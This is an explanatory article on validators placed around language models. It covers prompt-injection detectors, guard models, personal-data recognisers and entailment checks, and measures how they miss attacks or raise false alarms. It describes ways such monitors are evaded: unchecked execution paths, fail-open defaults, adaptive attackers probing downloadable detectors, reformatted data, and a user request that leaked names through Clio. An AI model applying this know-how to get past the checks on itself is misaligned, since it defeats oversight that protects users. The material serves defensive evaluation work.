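# How Specialised Validators Around Language Models Hold Up Against Adversarial Inputs

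## What a validator is and where it sits around a language model

A validator is a separate check on text entering or leaving a large language model, tied to an action such as allowing, blocking or redacting that text. Companies that build products on a language model usually place small programs of this kind between the model and the customer. Vendors sell them as guardrails, filters, shields or rails. The model being checked, which produces text by continuing the text it is given, is called the generator.

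The definition of a validator includes the action that follows a detection. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosting models and the applications around them, builders can choose what happens when a control detects a risk in a model's text. The control can either annotate the text or annotate and block it. If it only annotates, the text still reaches the user unless the application's own code acts on the annotation.

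Builders use validators to guard against ordinary mistakes, such as an answer that reveals a phone number, and against adversarial input, which is text written deliberately to make the system err. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish two forms of adversarial input. Jailbreaking induces a model to violate its safety policies, and prompt injection gets a model or application to treat attacker-controlled text as instructions. How validators hold up against such input is a harder question than how they perform on everyday traffic.

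### One request, followed through

In a task from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, a customer asks a bank's assistant to change a password and pay a bill. Agents are language models that act by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services.

The customer's message first goes through an input check. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical one. The service checks the message against all the builder's configured policies in parallel to save time. If any policy triggers, the service discards the generator's output and sends the customer a message prewritten by the builder. Otherwise the message passes the check. Some input checks can also change the text. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, for example, an input rail may mask sensitive data and let the rest through.

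According to *Guardrails*, the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building kit, an input check runs alongside the generator by default. This spares the customer a delay, but the generator may already have run a tool by the time the verdict arrives. A builder can make the generator wait for the verdict instead. That seems the better choice for a bill payment, since a verdict that arrives after the money has left comes too late to stop it.

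The generator now proposes to call the password tool and then the payment tool, and a check on tool calls reads each proposal. In the design described in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the check receives the agent's current plan, the call and its arguments, and returns a pass, a block, or corrective feedback. The feedback might name a missing parameter, and the agent then revises its plan and tries again. If the agent runs out of retries, the check blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. Checks written for conversation are a poor substitute. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, a widely used family of safety classifiers from Meta, classifies a destructive shell command based on the surrounding text rather than on whether the command can be undone. For cancellations, edits and similar side effects, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing the run until a person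 approves.

Tools also return text, such as the password tool's one-line confirmation, "Password updated." A further check runs on the result before it reaches the generator, because it can contain text written by a stranger. If the check flags the result, the deployment drops it or stops the task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran a published classifier called PIGuard on this confirmation. PIGuard gave it a score of 1.00, the highest possible probability of an attack. In a deployment that drops flagged results, the customer's request would fail at this step even though no attacker was involved.

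When the agent finishes, an output check reads the final answer. AWS's service can replace the answer with a prepared message or mask the sensitive parts. Guardrails AI, a company that publishes ready-made validators, lets the builder choose what happens. The options in its *Provenance NLI* include asking the generator again, repairing the text, filtering it and raising an error, but the default is to do nothing. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that an output check, unlike the checks before it, can still stop a bad response after an attack has influenced the agent.

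Validators can check only text that crosses a checkpoint. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, listed fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. They concluded that five of them, including a process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has returned, bypass every placement except monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Their test workload exercised only four of the fifteen paths, so most of their table rests on analysis rather than testing. Product documentation also shows gaps. In OpenAI's kit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. In Foundry, an agent's own set of controls entirely replaces that of its underlying model, so the agent has no tool-call checkpoint if its builder forgets to configure one.

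A validator can also crash. By default, a separate OpenAI guardrails library then reports no violation and continues, but it has a strict mode that raises an error instead. For cybersecurity work, however, OpenAI advises builders to refuse the action if the review fails or times out.

### The kinds of validator, and why builders choose narrow ones

The simplest kind of validator is the pattern matcher, which applies hand-written rules to characters. A rule might be a list of forbidden words or a regular expression, which describes a text pattern such as sixteen digits in a row. A named-entity recogniser is a model that marks names, places and other entities, often to find personal data. Products often combine the two. In Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal data, a recogniser may use rules, a trained model or both.

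Entailment models judge whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis, so they can check an answer against the documents it should be based on. Guard models, such as Llama Guard, are language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) to classify prompts or responses against a safety policy. Detectors such as PIGuard are similar but look only for planted instructions. The fifteen detectors that Liu tested have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The last kind is the model judge, a general-purpose language model that receives a written question, such as "does this text try to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for?", and gives a verdict.

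Expense and delay are two reasons not to put a second large model at every checkpoint, since a check may run on every message and every tool result. OpenAI's documentation suggests running a lightweight model as a check before an expensive one, and AWS doesn't charge for the generator when its input check blocks a prompt. Output checks save less because, as *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) observes, they depend on the generator's output and have more data to process.

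Builders also want predictability. A regular expression gives the same verdict on the same text every time, and an engineer can read the rule to see why, but the verdict can still be wrong. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) included a simple rule-based detector as a lower bound in its comparison. The detector caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test and flagged 22.9% of a set of harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions.

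Separate maintenance is perhaps the most practical reason. A builder can add or replace a detector without changing the generator, which is why Liu considers detectors the cheapest defence to deploy. But separately maintained filters can also change after a customer has tested them. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically and advises customers to keep testing, since last month's measurements may not describe the current filter. Ease of maintenance can also lead builders to use one model for several checks. *Persona Guardrail* compared four designs and chose a single 30-billion-parameter language model to check both input and output, partly because one model is easier to maintain. If that model fails to understand something in the input, it may well fail to understand it in the output too.

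### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most trained validators return a number rather than a yes or no. Write s(x) for the score of a text x, usually between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning greater suspicion. The builder picks a threshold θ, and the validator stops the text when s(x) ≥ θ. Two error rates follow:

- The miss rate is the share of inputs that should be stopped which the validator lets through: the probability that s(x) < θ, given that x is an attack or other forbidden text.
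- The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that the validator stops: the probability that s(x) ≥ θ, given that x is acceptable.

Research papers call the miss rate the false negative rate and the false alarm rate the false positive rate. Raising the threshold θ lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate, so neither figure means much alone. Liu's tests of PIGuard show how steep this trade-off can be. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo tool results. A task involves several results and a single alarm stops it, so 59.8% of tasks would have failed. At the threshold that held false alarms to 1%, PIGuard missed 97.9% of the injected results in the main AgentDojo set.

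Changing the threshold θ does not fix an error that the validator makes with a confident score. For one detector in Shire and Kim's study, 62.8% of the harmless but security-flavoured prompts scored 0.1 or below and 32.1% scored 0.9 or above, so moving θ between those two values changes almost none of the decisions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which a real attack gets a very low score. A system that uses the score as a measure of trust will then treat the attack as very likely to be safe.

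### What rare attacks do to the alarms

A validator's miss rate and false alarm rate can both look good even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are attacks. A validator with a 10% miss rate catches 900 of the attacks. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also stops 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only 900 of its 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

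The share of alarms that are real is the precision. With π for the share of attacks in the traffic, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate,

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

The table keeps the same validator and changes only the traffic.

| Attacks per 1,000,000 requests | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
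| 10,000 (1%) | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Published tests tend to use attack rates near the top of such a table or above it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in records of agents' actions. In the test sets that also contained normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. The researchers then trained their own detector, which ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of difficult harmless sessions moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117. A false alarm rate therefore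 depends on the harmless text used in the test as much as on the validator.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the validator automatically refuses each request it flags, it turns away 1% of legitimate requests. If it sends each alarm to an analyst, the analyst reads about a dozen for every attack found. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through the same arithmetic for defences against impersonation, says that more false alarms may be justified when the response is a callback before a large transfer than when it is blocking routine calls. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of what is checked. This is a reason to put the strictest validator on the bank assistant's payment call.

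### What the attacker controls and knows

The 10% figure in the example is based on attacks arriving at random. In practice, an attacker chooses them, so the miss rate depends on which text the attacker can write and what they know about the validator.

A hostile user controls their own prompt, and someone without an account may control a document the assistant retrieves or a field in a tool's output. Liu's examples are a calendar description, a review on a booking site and a cell in a table. Validators therefore have to be placed where they can check both routes. Microsoft scans for attacks in the user's prompt at the input checkpoint, and for instructions hidden in documents at both the input and tool-result checkpoints. A system that checks only the user's message does not examine retrieved documents or tool results.

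Some of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested ignore the content of tool results and use features such as their length. An attacker who writes part of a result can still influence these detectors, because that part adds to the length. The output check, by contrast, examines text from the generator, so an outsider can shape that text only by influencing the generator.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they are attacking. In Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's scheme, a basic prompt user sees the outputs and may know which public family the model belongs to, but not the hidden instructions or the model's weights (its learned parameters). An adaptive query attacker submits many inputs and uses the responses to improve them. Attackers can know far more than this about many validators. Liu drew most of his fifteen detectors from the most downloaded ones on Hugging Face,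 a public repository of models. Anyone can download the same files and test attacks on them privately, where no rate limit or abuse monitor applies.

### Three levels of testing

A published miss rate can come from any of three quite different situations, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

Distribution shift is any difference between the text a validator processes in use and the text its developers trained or tested it on, such as a different subject, another language, or records in a data format instead of sentences. It can happen without an attacker. Shire and Kim trained one detector that did very well on held-out text similar to its training data. When they gave it attacks written in programming vocabulary, it caught 43.5% of them. On legal text it still caught nearly all the attacks but also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages, with large differences between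 training runs.

A test on a fixed set of attacks uses a list compiled beforehand, with no attacks written in response to the validator under test. The result is an average over that list, and often over a single format. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code answers, at a 1% false alarm rate. At the same false alarm rate, it caught 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data had included more than a thousand full BIPIA inputs, and Liu concludes that a benchmark score mostly measures how closely the test inputs resemble the training inputs in form.

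An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the input to it. A fixed-set test estimates how often s(x) falls below θ when x comes from a given list. An adaptive attacker needs only one x that falls below θ and still succeeds against the generator, and can keep searching until they find it. If the miss rate were 10% and each try were independent, even an unskilled attacker would get at least one attack through in ten tries about 65% of the time.

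This is why a good result at one level is weak evidence about the next. Shire and Kim's best detector caught 98.7% of attacks disguised by character-level changes such as look-alike letters. Its training data included the same families of disguise, so, as they say, the figure measures sensitivity to known alterations and not robustness to new ones. Liu calls his own detection rates upper bounds for a similar reason. A good result against adaptive attackers does not guarantee a good result on ordinary traffic either, since a validator that blocks everything would defeat every such attacker and still be useless. Adaptive tests remain uncommon, and only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included them.

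Even a good adaptive test of the validator alone doesn't show how often attacks succeed against the whole system. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define a successful jailbreak of a guarded system as one in which the validator allows the text and the generator produces harmful content. Suppose that a validator misses 10% of attacks and the generator on its own would comply with 20%. If the two failures are unrelated, 2% of attacks succeed. If the generator complies with every attack that the validator misses, 10% succeed, and the generator's own training adds no protection. The joint miss rate, the share of attacks that every layer lets through, could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and it can't be calculated from the two separate rates. Evaluating a validator therefore requires finding out what makes validators of its kind miss attacks, and whether it misses the same inputs that the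 generator mishandles.

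## Pattern matchers and named-entity recognisers

Pattern matchers are the easiest validators to analyse, because anyone with the rules can work out what they will miss. Named-entity recognisers learn from labelled examples, so their mistakes are harder to predict. Developers mostly use both to find personal data, such as card numbers and home addresses, so tests tend to measure how much of it they miss.

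### How a rule finds a card number

The regular expression `\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}` matches sixteen digits in groups of four, with at most one space or hyphen between groups. A matching program starts at the first character of a text and compares it with the first part of the pattern. If the character fits, the program moves on to the next character and the next part. If nothing fits, it starts again one character after its previous starting point. It reports a match when it reaches the end of the pattern.

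In the sentence "My card is 4111 1111 1111 1111", the program fails at every starting point until it reaches the 4. From there, sixteen digits and three spaces fit the pattern. (Payment companies publish this number for testing software, and it belongs to no customer.)

The pattern would also match a sixteen-digit order number. To remove such false alarms, many detectors add a checksum, an arithmetic test that genuine numbers are designed to pass. Most payment cards use the Luhn formula, which doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

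| Digit | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Result | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The results add up to 30, so the number is valid. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the check would fail.

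A number passes the Luhn check if its total is a multiple of 10. Exactly one final digit achieves this for any first fifteen digits, so about one in ten random sixteen-digit strings passes. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that replaces personal data in a query before it leaves the user's computer, and claims that the Luhn check "eliminates" false alarms from serial numbers and tracking codes. It is more realistic to expect the check to remove nine tenths of them, the figure the paper gives for the similar checksum on American bank routing numbers.

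A checksum can only remove alarms, so it can't lower the miss rate and may raise it. The Luhn formula, which was designed to catch typing errors, catches every error in a single digit. If a customer mistypes one digit of a card number, a strict validator will reject the match and let the text through with the other fifteen digits correct. Pdf Tools, a company that sells redaction software, lets builders decide whether a failed checksum rejects the match or only lowers its confidence score.

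A rule can also depend on nearby words. Jathanna's rule for driving licence numbers applies only if a phrase such as "driver's license" appears within 60 characters. It made no errors in Jathanna's test, whereas only 35% of the alarms from Presidio's licence recogniser were correct. The comparison probably favours Jathanna's program, because a language model wrote the 1,124 test queries and Jathanna tuned some of the program's thresholds on them. The rule also misses any licence number without such a phrase nearby.

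### Reformatting and canonicalisation

A pattern matcher compares characters, and people routinely change the characters without changing the meaning when they dictate numbers, hide email addresses from spammers or copy text out of a badly formatted document. People recognise "john at example dot com" as an email address, and so do most language models, but a rule that requires the @ symbol misses it. The card pattern above allows at most one space between groups of digits, so an accidental double space breaks the match.

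The usual remedy is canonicalisation, or converting text to one standard form before checking it. For card numbers, a program might change wide digits, which some East Asian keyboards produce, to ordinary ones and then remove spaces and hyphens. One strict pattern then matches many ways of writing the same number.

Text has to be converted to standard characters before it is checked. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists checking first as a weakness. Suppose a filter misses a forbidden word because the sender used wide letters. If a later step converts them to ordinary letters, the generator receives the forbidden word. GCVE's *CWE-180* recommends decoding text fully before validating it and never decoding the same input twice, since a second decoding can introduce dangerous text after the check.

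This advice suits programs that accept one fixed format. A generator accepts text in almost any format, including some encoded text that a validator may not be able to read, so no list of conversions covers everything. Builders must also choose which version of the text to forward. If the validator checks a cleaned copy and forwards the original, the generator receives text that nothing has checked. Forwarding the cleaned copy avoids that but can damage legitimate content such as program code, where spacing may matter.

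Canonicalisation can also create false alarms. If a program removes all spaces, a ten-digit phone number followed by a six-digit reference becomes a sixteen-digit string, which has a one in ten chance of passing the Luhn check. Looser patterns also cause false alarms. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that Presidio caught every date of birth in a set of untidy texts, but only 49.2% of its alarms for that category were correct. It had flagged standalone numbers such as "6574" as dates. In Jathanna's test, the figure was 50.8%. These figures are low partly because Presidio's recogniser looks for any date or time, while both tests counted only birth dates. A builder who wants to hide only birth dates would still have to deal with the extra alarms.

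Developers sometimes respond to false alarms by turning a detector off. Equalify, a university project that uses Presidio on course materials, stopped detecting people, dates and places because Presidio often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for personal data. The project kept only pattern-based detectors, for items such as email addresses and card numbers. This removes those false alarms, but the system now misses every name.

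### Lists of what is forbidden and what is allowed

A rule can be a deny-list, which blocks only what it lists, or an allow-list, which lets through only what it lists. A spelling that the rule's writer did not foresee is therefore a miss for a deny-list and a false alarm for an allow-list.

Allow-lists are therefore safer against an attacker, but they need a situation with few acceptable inputs. The bank assistant in the earlier example could allow payments only to accounts the customer has already saved. A planted instruction could not then send money to a new account, however it was worded, though it might still send money to the wrong saved one. Nobody can write a comparable list of acceptable sentences for a conversation, so rules suit proposed actions better than free text. One layer of 174 rules for agents' actions comes up again in the measurements of joint misses.

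Microsoft's documentation for Presidio covers both deny-lists and allow-lists. In a detector of personal data, an allow-list is usually a list of exceptions, such as a company's own name, that the detector should not flag. These exceptions can cause misses. If a customer has the same name as the company, the detector will ignore the customer's name too.

### How a recogniser labels words and joins them

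Names have no fixed format that a rule could describe. When Jathanna used only patterns, the program found none of the people's names in the test, and its overall F1 score was 65.1%. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of items that the detector finds (one minus the miss rate). Adding a recogniser from spaCy, an open-source text-processing library, raised the F1 score by 31.5 percentage points.

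A recogniser splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how well each possible label fits each token. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a free OpenAI model that finds eight kinds of private information, including names, addresses and passwords. Each kind has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of an item and for a single-token item. Ordinary text has one label, which brings the total to 33.

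The model card's example is "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." If each word is one token, the model should label "Ben" as the beginning of a name and "Morgan" as its end, "lives" and "at" as ordinary text, and "12", "3rd" and "St." as the beginning, middle and end of an address. The program then joins each run of matching labels into a span, which the application can mask or remove.

Choosing the likeliest label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose the model gives "Ben" these probabilities:

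- ordinary text: 0.50
- beginning of a name: 0.45
- single-token name: 0.05

And suppose it gives "Morgan" these:

- end of a name: 0.80
- ordinary text: 0.12
- single-token name: 0.08

Choosing the most likely label for each word separately would mark "Ben" as ordinary text and "Morgan" as the end of a name, which leaves a name with no beginning. Privacy Filter instead compares whole sequences of labels and excludes impossible ones. Labelling the two words as the beginning and end of a name scores 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, while labelling both as ordinary text scores 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.06, so the program marks "Ben Morgan" as one name. It finds the best sequence with the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method that avoids scoring every possible sequence individually. Builders can also adjust how readily the program starts or continues a span. Making it do so more readily, like lowering the threshold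 θ, catches more private data but causes more false alarms.

The probabilities come from regularities in the training text. A word that often appeared there as a name will score highly, and so will a capitalised word in mid-sentence or a word that follows "my name is". OpenAI measured the effect of such clues by writing the same kinds of data with an explanatory phrase before the item, with one after it and with none. Overall recall was 0.863 with the phrase before, 0.705 with it after and 0.584 with no phrase. For phone numbers, recall fell from 0.919 with the phrase before to 0.318 with none. Recall for email addresses was 0.962 even without a phrase, probably because they have a distinctive format, whereas a string of digits could be many things.

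Capital letters help a recogniser find names, but people don't always type them. Jathanna's program discards a place name that begins with a lower-case letter in mid-sentence, assuming it is an ordinary noun. This reduces false alarms, but someone who types "i live in boston" may get no protection. Converting all text to lower case during canonicalisation helps a word list, which then needs only one spelling of each word, but it removes one of the recogniser's best clues. A builder who uses both may have to give each a different version of the text.

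### How Presidio combines rules with a recogniser

Presidio runs several detectors on the same text. Some use regular expressions to find items with a fixed format, such as card numbers. For names and places, it uses a trained recogniser, which is spaCy's by default. Each detection has a confidence score, which relevant words nearby can raise. According to Microsoft's documentation, the default minimum score for reporting a detection is 0, so Presidio reports even very doubtful matches. Equalify sets the minimum to 0.85.

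Combining pattern matching with named-entity recognition covers more kinds of data than either method alone, but it doesn't add an independent check on names. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests, Presidio's recall exactly matched spaCy's for both people and places. Adding Presidio with its default settings doesn't improve name detection for a builder who already uses spaCy.

### Misses without an attacker

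Zafar and Nowaczyk studied how well personal-data detectors work on the untidy text that people type. They wrote 100 clean examples with proper punctuation and 560 shifted ones, using invented personal data in both sets. The shifted examples were of seven kinds, including typing errors, abbreviations, missing punctuation and a mixture of two languages. They tested spaCy, Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose language model that they instructed to list the personal data in each text.

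| Type of data | spaCy, clean → shifted | Presidio, clean → shifted | Qwen2.5-3B, clean → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 27.5% → 54.3% | 27.5% → 54.3% | 6.2% → 52.9% |
| Card number | not tested | 10.0% → 30.0% | 0% → 45.7% |
| Phone number | not tested | 20.0% → 23.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Person | 3.3% → 4.9% | 3.3% → 4.9% | 26.7% → 22.3% |
| Email address | not tested | 0% → 4.8% | 0% → 6.2% |
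| Social security number | not tested | 0% → 0% | 0% → 7.8% |

Recall fell from 0.725 to 0.457 for spaCy and Presidio on locations, and from 1.000 to 0.543 for Qwen on card numbers. Presidio found every American social security number in both sets because the untidy writing around the numbers left their format intact. It did worse on card numbers, where unusual spacing broke the pattern. Its email rule missed addresses with "at" and "dot" written out.

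Recall for people's names hardly changed. Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest that capital letters and familiar name words helped, which is plausible, though they did not test the two separately. In several of the errors they print, names are still capitalised even where the rest of the text is very informal. If the whole set is like that, we can infer little from the result about names in lower case.

Some of these misses matter less than they appear to in the table. The researchers counted a detection as correct only if the detector also gave the right type. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers and included city names in longer street addresses. An application that masks every kind of personal data would have hidden both. But the researchers also accepted any overlap between the detected span and the true one, so a partly covered item counted as found. The clean set is also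 small, with about 39 labelled items per data type on average.

For 14 of the 560 shifted examples, Qwen's answer was too malformed for the program to read, and the researchers counted everything it should have found in those texts as missed. A real application needs a rule for handling unreadable answers, as it does for crashes.

Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running all three kinds of detector in parallel, so that an item goes undetected only if all three miss it, but they did not test this arrangement. It should help with card numbers, where Presidio and Qwen fail for different reasons. It may help less with locations, since all three detectors did badly on them and two of the three use the same model.

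### Real names that look like something else

A recogniser that relies on familiar name forms will do worse on people with unfamiliar names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) collects about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organisation, a medical syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. Adomite, for example, is a surname, and adamite is a mineral. The researchers put the names into two-sentence texts that make sense with either meaning, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. For comparison, they used 200 popular American first names.

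Flair, a conventional recogniser, had recall of 0.965 on the popular names and 0.83 on the ambiguous ones, but found only 41% of the names that resemble minerals. Recall for PrivateAI, a commercial product, fell from 0.995 on the popular names to 0.72 on the ambiguous ones, and it found 18% of the mineral-like names. Large language models were not reliably better. GPT-5 also scored 0.72 overall and found 12% of the mineral-like names. Most of the systems gave different results for at least 10% of the names when the surrounding text changed, even though the texts had similar structures and themes.

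Some of this difficulty comes from the names in the test, which people also misclassify. When the researchers asked 204 people to classify the names that models often got wrong, the respondents recognised about two thirds of them as human, but only a third of those that resemble minerals. However, a redaction tool can mask a doubtful word without determining what it refers to. Pham and colleagues point out that a wrong label is less serious than no label, since an application may mask places and organisations too. But models often left mineral-like names out of their lists entirely.

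In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that two newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, did much better, finding 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names with no false detections. That doesn't help an application that uses a small recogniser to save money, which will keep missing the same people's names because they don't change between documents.

### What accidental misses imply about deliberate ones

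Nobody in these tests was trying to hide anything, so the results suggest a minimum for what a deliberate attacker could exploit. An attacker can choose the writing style that causes the most misses. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests, spaCy's F1 score was 0.770 on conversational text but 0.522 on text with typing errors, a difference hidden by an average over all seven styles. Anyone can also download spaCy and Presidio and practise on them, as with the detectors that Liu tested.

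The argument assumes that the attacker controls how the data appears. An employee trying to get customer records past an output check has that control, and someone who plants instructions that make the generator change the format of its answer has some control. An attacker who can't edit a document or influence the generator's answer has to hope for an accidental miss. The minimum applies to styles of text, not to whole products. A company whose customers fill in tidy forms may see fewer accidental misses than Zafar and Nowaczyk did, but an attacker could still send it untidy text.

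Zafar and Nowaczyk call their results "likely a lower bound" for a different reason. They varied the style of the text but not its subject, and real systems also have to handle the vocabulary of medicine, law or finance.

### Tests with altered formats

OpenAI also tested Privacy Filter on formats chosen to make private data harder to find. Language models wrote the test sentences, which did not come from the same process as the training data. The table gives the larger groups.

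| Change to the text | Examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 0.631 | 0.699 |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 0.674 | 0.715 |
| Private data described as something else | 178 | 0.687 | 0.728 |
| Letters replaced by phonetic alphabet words | 115 | 0.694 | 0.273 |
| Line breaks inside an item | 219 | 0.812 | 0.453 |
| Look-alike symbols | 247 | 0.907 | 0.824 |
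| "At" and "dot" written out or in brackets | 85 | 0.976 | 0.561 |

The trained model handled written-out email and web addresses well, while Presidio's rules tend to miss them. It did worst on unusual spacing, perhaps because extra spaces break an item into tokens unlike anything in the training data. Removing the spaces before the check could fix much of this. Turning number words back into digits is harder because each language needs its own conversion.

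Altered text also caused false alarms. When the test spelled out letters with the phonetic alphabet, only 27.3% of the model's detections were correct. De Bourcy and colleagues attribute this to words in the alphabet such as "Charlie" and "Oscar", which are also names. A builder who makes the model more sensitive in order to catch altered data should expect more of these false alarms.

For comparison, Privacy Filter's recall was 0.98 on PII-Masking-300k, a large public collection of artificial examples. The whole gap can't be attributed to formatting, because the sentences are different and the model card gives no results for the altered sentences in their ordinary form. The results also come from a fixed set, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

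The model can also miss an item when the text that identifies it is far away. In one test, the writer says early on that a code word will stand for an account number, then gives the number much later, next to the code word. Recall fell as the gap grew. De Bourcy and colleagues think the training data contained too few examples of this kind. The model's design may contribute, since each of its eight layers lets a token use information from only 128 tokens on either side.

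### Replacing rules with a language model

Builders can respond to altered formats by writing more rules. *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with a redactor built on a general-purpose language model. The researchers trained an open model on reports about cyberattacks, then prompted it to repeat email addresses, network addresses and other details from those reports. Writers in this field often put brackets around the dots in an address, partly to prevent accidental clicks on dangerous links.

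The researchers extended Presidio with patterns for the common alterations. In the example they print, the extended version removed some altered addresses and left others. The language model removed all of them, with only a few examples of altered addresses in its instructions. Batan Arachchige and colleagues call the extra patterns "inherently reactive", because someone has to write a new one for each new alteration.

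Their main measurements also favour the language model. With GPT-4o mini as the redactor, no email or network address from the training reports remained in the outputs, and less data leaked than with Presidio in every category. The comparison is not quite fair, because the language-model system could refuse a suspicious prompt before the generator answered, while Presidio could only clean up the answer. The researchers also counted only exact copies of items from the training data as leaks, so an address written in a new altered form would not count as a leak for either system. The evidence on altered addresses therefore comes mostly from the printed example, not the leakage figures.

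Unlike a regular expression, a language model can also treat the text it is checking as an instruction. Pham and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. Clio first prompts Claude to summarise each conversation and leave out names. The researchers gave it invented conversations in which a user wanted a short text paraphrased. In some, the user also asked for an unusual, ambiguous name to stay exactly as written. This innocent request was not addressed to Clio, but it raised the share of summaries containing the name from 3.9% to 18.2%. Popular names appeared in 7.6% of summaries with or without the request.

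Clio has a later step in which Claude rates how easily a text could identify someone. The researchers ran this step on the summaries that had leaked a name because of the user's request. The privacy rating almost always fell for popular names, as it should, but it stayed the same or rose in about 10% of cases with ambiguous names, so the second check sometimes missed the same names as the first.

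## Entailment models that check whether an answer is supported

Pattern matchers and named-entity recognisers can find a card number in an answer, but they can't tell whether the answer is made up. Suppose a bank's assistant tells a customer that closing an account is free, when the bank's terms set a fee of £25. The sentence contains no forbidden word and no personal data. To catch the error, a validator has to compare the sentence with the terms, and builders use entailment models to do this.

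These validators perform natural language inference, taking the premise from the reference documents and the hypothesis from the generator's answer. Vendors often sell the check as groundedness or hallucination detection. A miss is an unsupported claim that the validator passes, and a false alarm is a supported claim that it rejects.

### From an answer to a score

Most entailment models return three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. The premise "Closing an account costs £25" entails "Closing an account costs money" and contradicts "Closing an account is free". It neither entails nor contradicts "Closing an account takes two days", so that pair is neutral.

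An answer usually makes several claims, and the documents may run to hundreds of pages, so a program has to break both into pieces. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, describes a typical pipeline:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, the program finds the passage in the documents that is closest in meaning.
3. The entailment model takes the passage as premise and the claim as hypothesis, and returns the probability of entailment, P(entail).
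4. The program averages these probabilities over all N claims and subtracts the result from 1.

The score is therefore

s = 1 − (1/N) Σ P(entail).

The validator stops the answer when s reaches the threshold θ.

By default, the Provenance NLI validator from Guardrails AI splits the answer and the sources into overlapping blocks of five sentences rather than separate claims. It compares each answer block with the single nearest source block and passes it if the confidence score is at least 0.3. If that score is the probability of entailment, a block can pass even when its estimated chance of being supported is only one in three.

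Cherif also describes a version that retrieves five passages for each claim, weights each result by the passage's relevance, and keeps the best one. This helps when the nearest passage is the wrong one, but it also gives an unsupported claim five chances of a mistaken match. If each irrelevant passage wrongly supports a claim 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one of the five will do so about 5% of the time. A passage that contradicts the claim also has no effect on the result as long as another passage supports it.

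Cherif's own measurements cover only 50 questions per subject and four small generators, which is too little data to rank the methods. Depending on the generator and subject, the entailment method ranked a wrong answer above a correct one between 33% and 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some groups contained only a few correct answers, so part of that range is probably due to chance.

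### How an average hides a false claim

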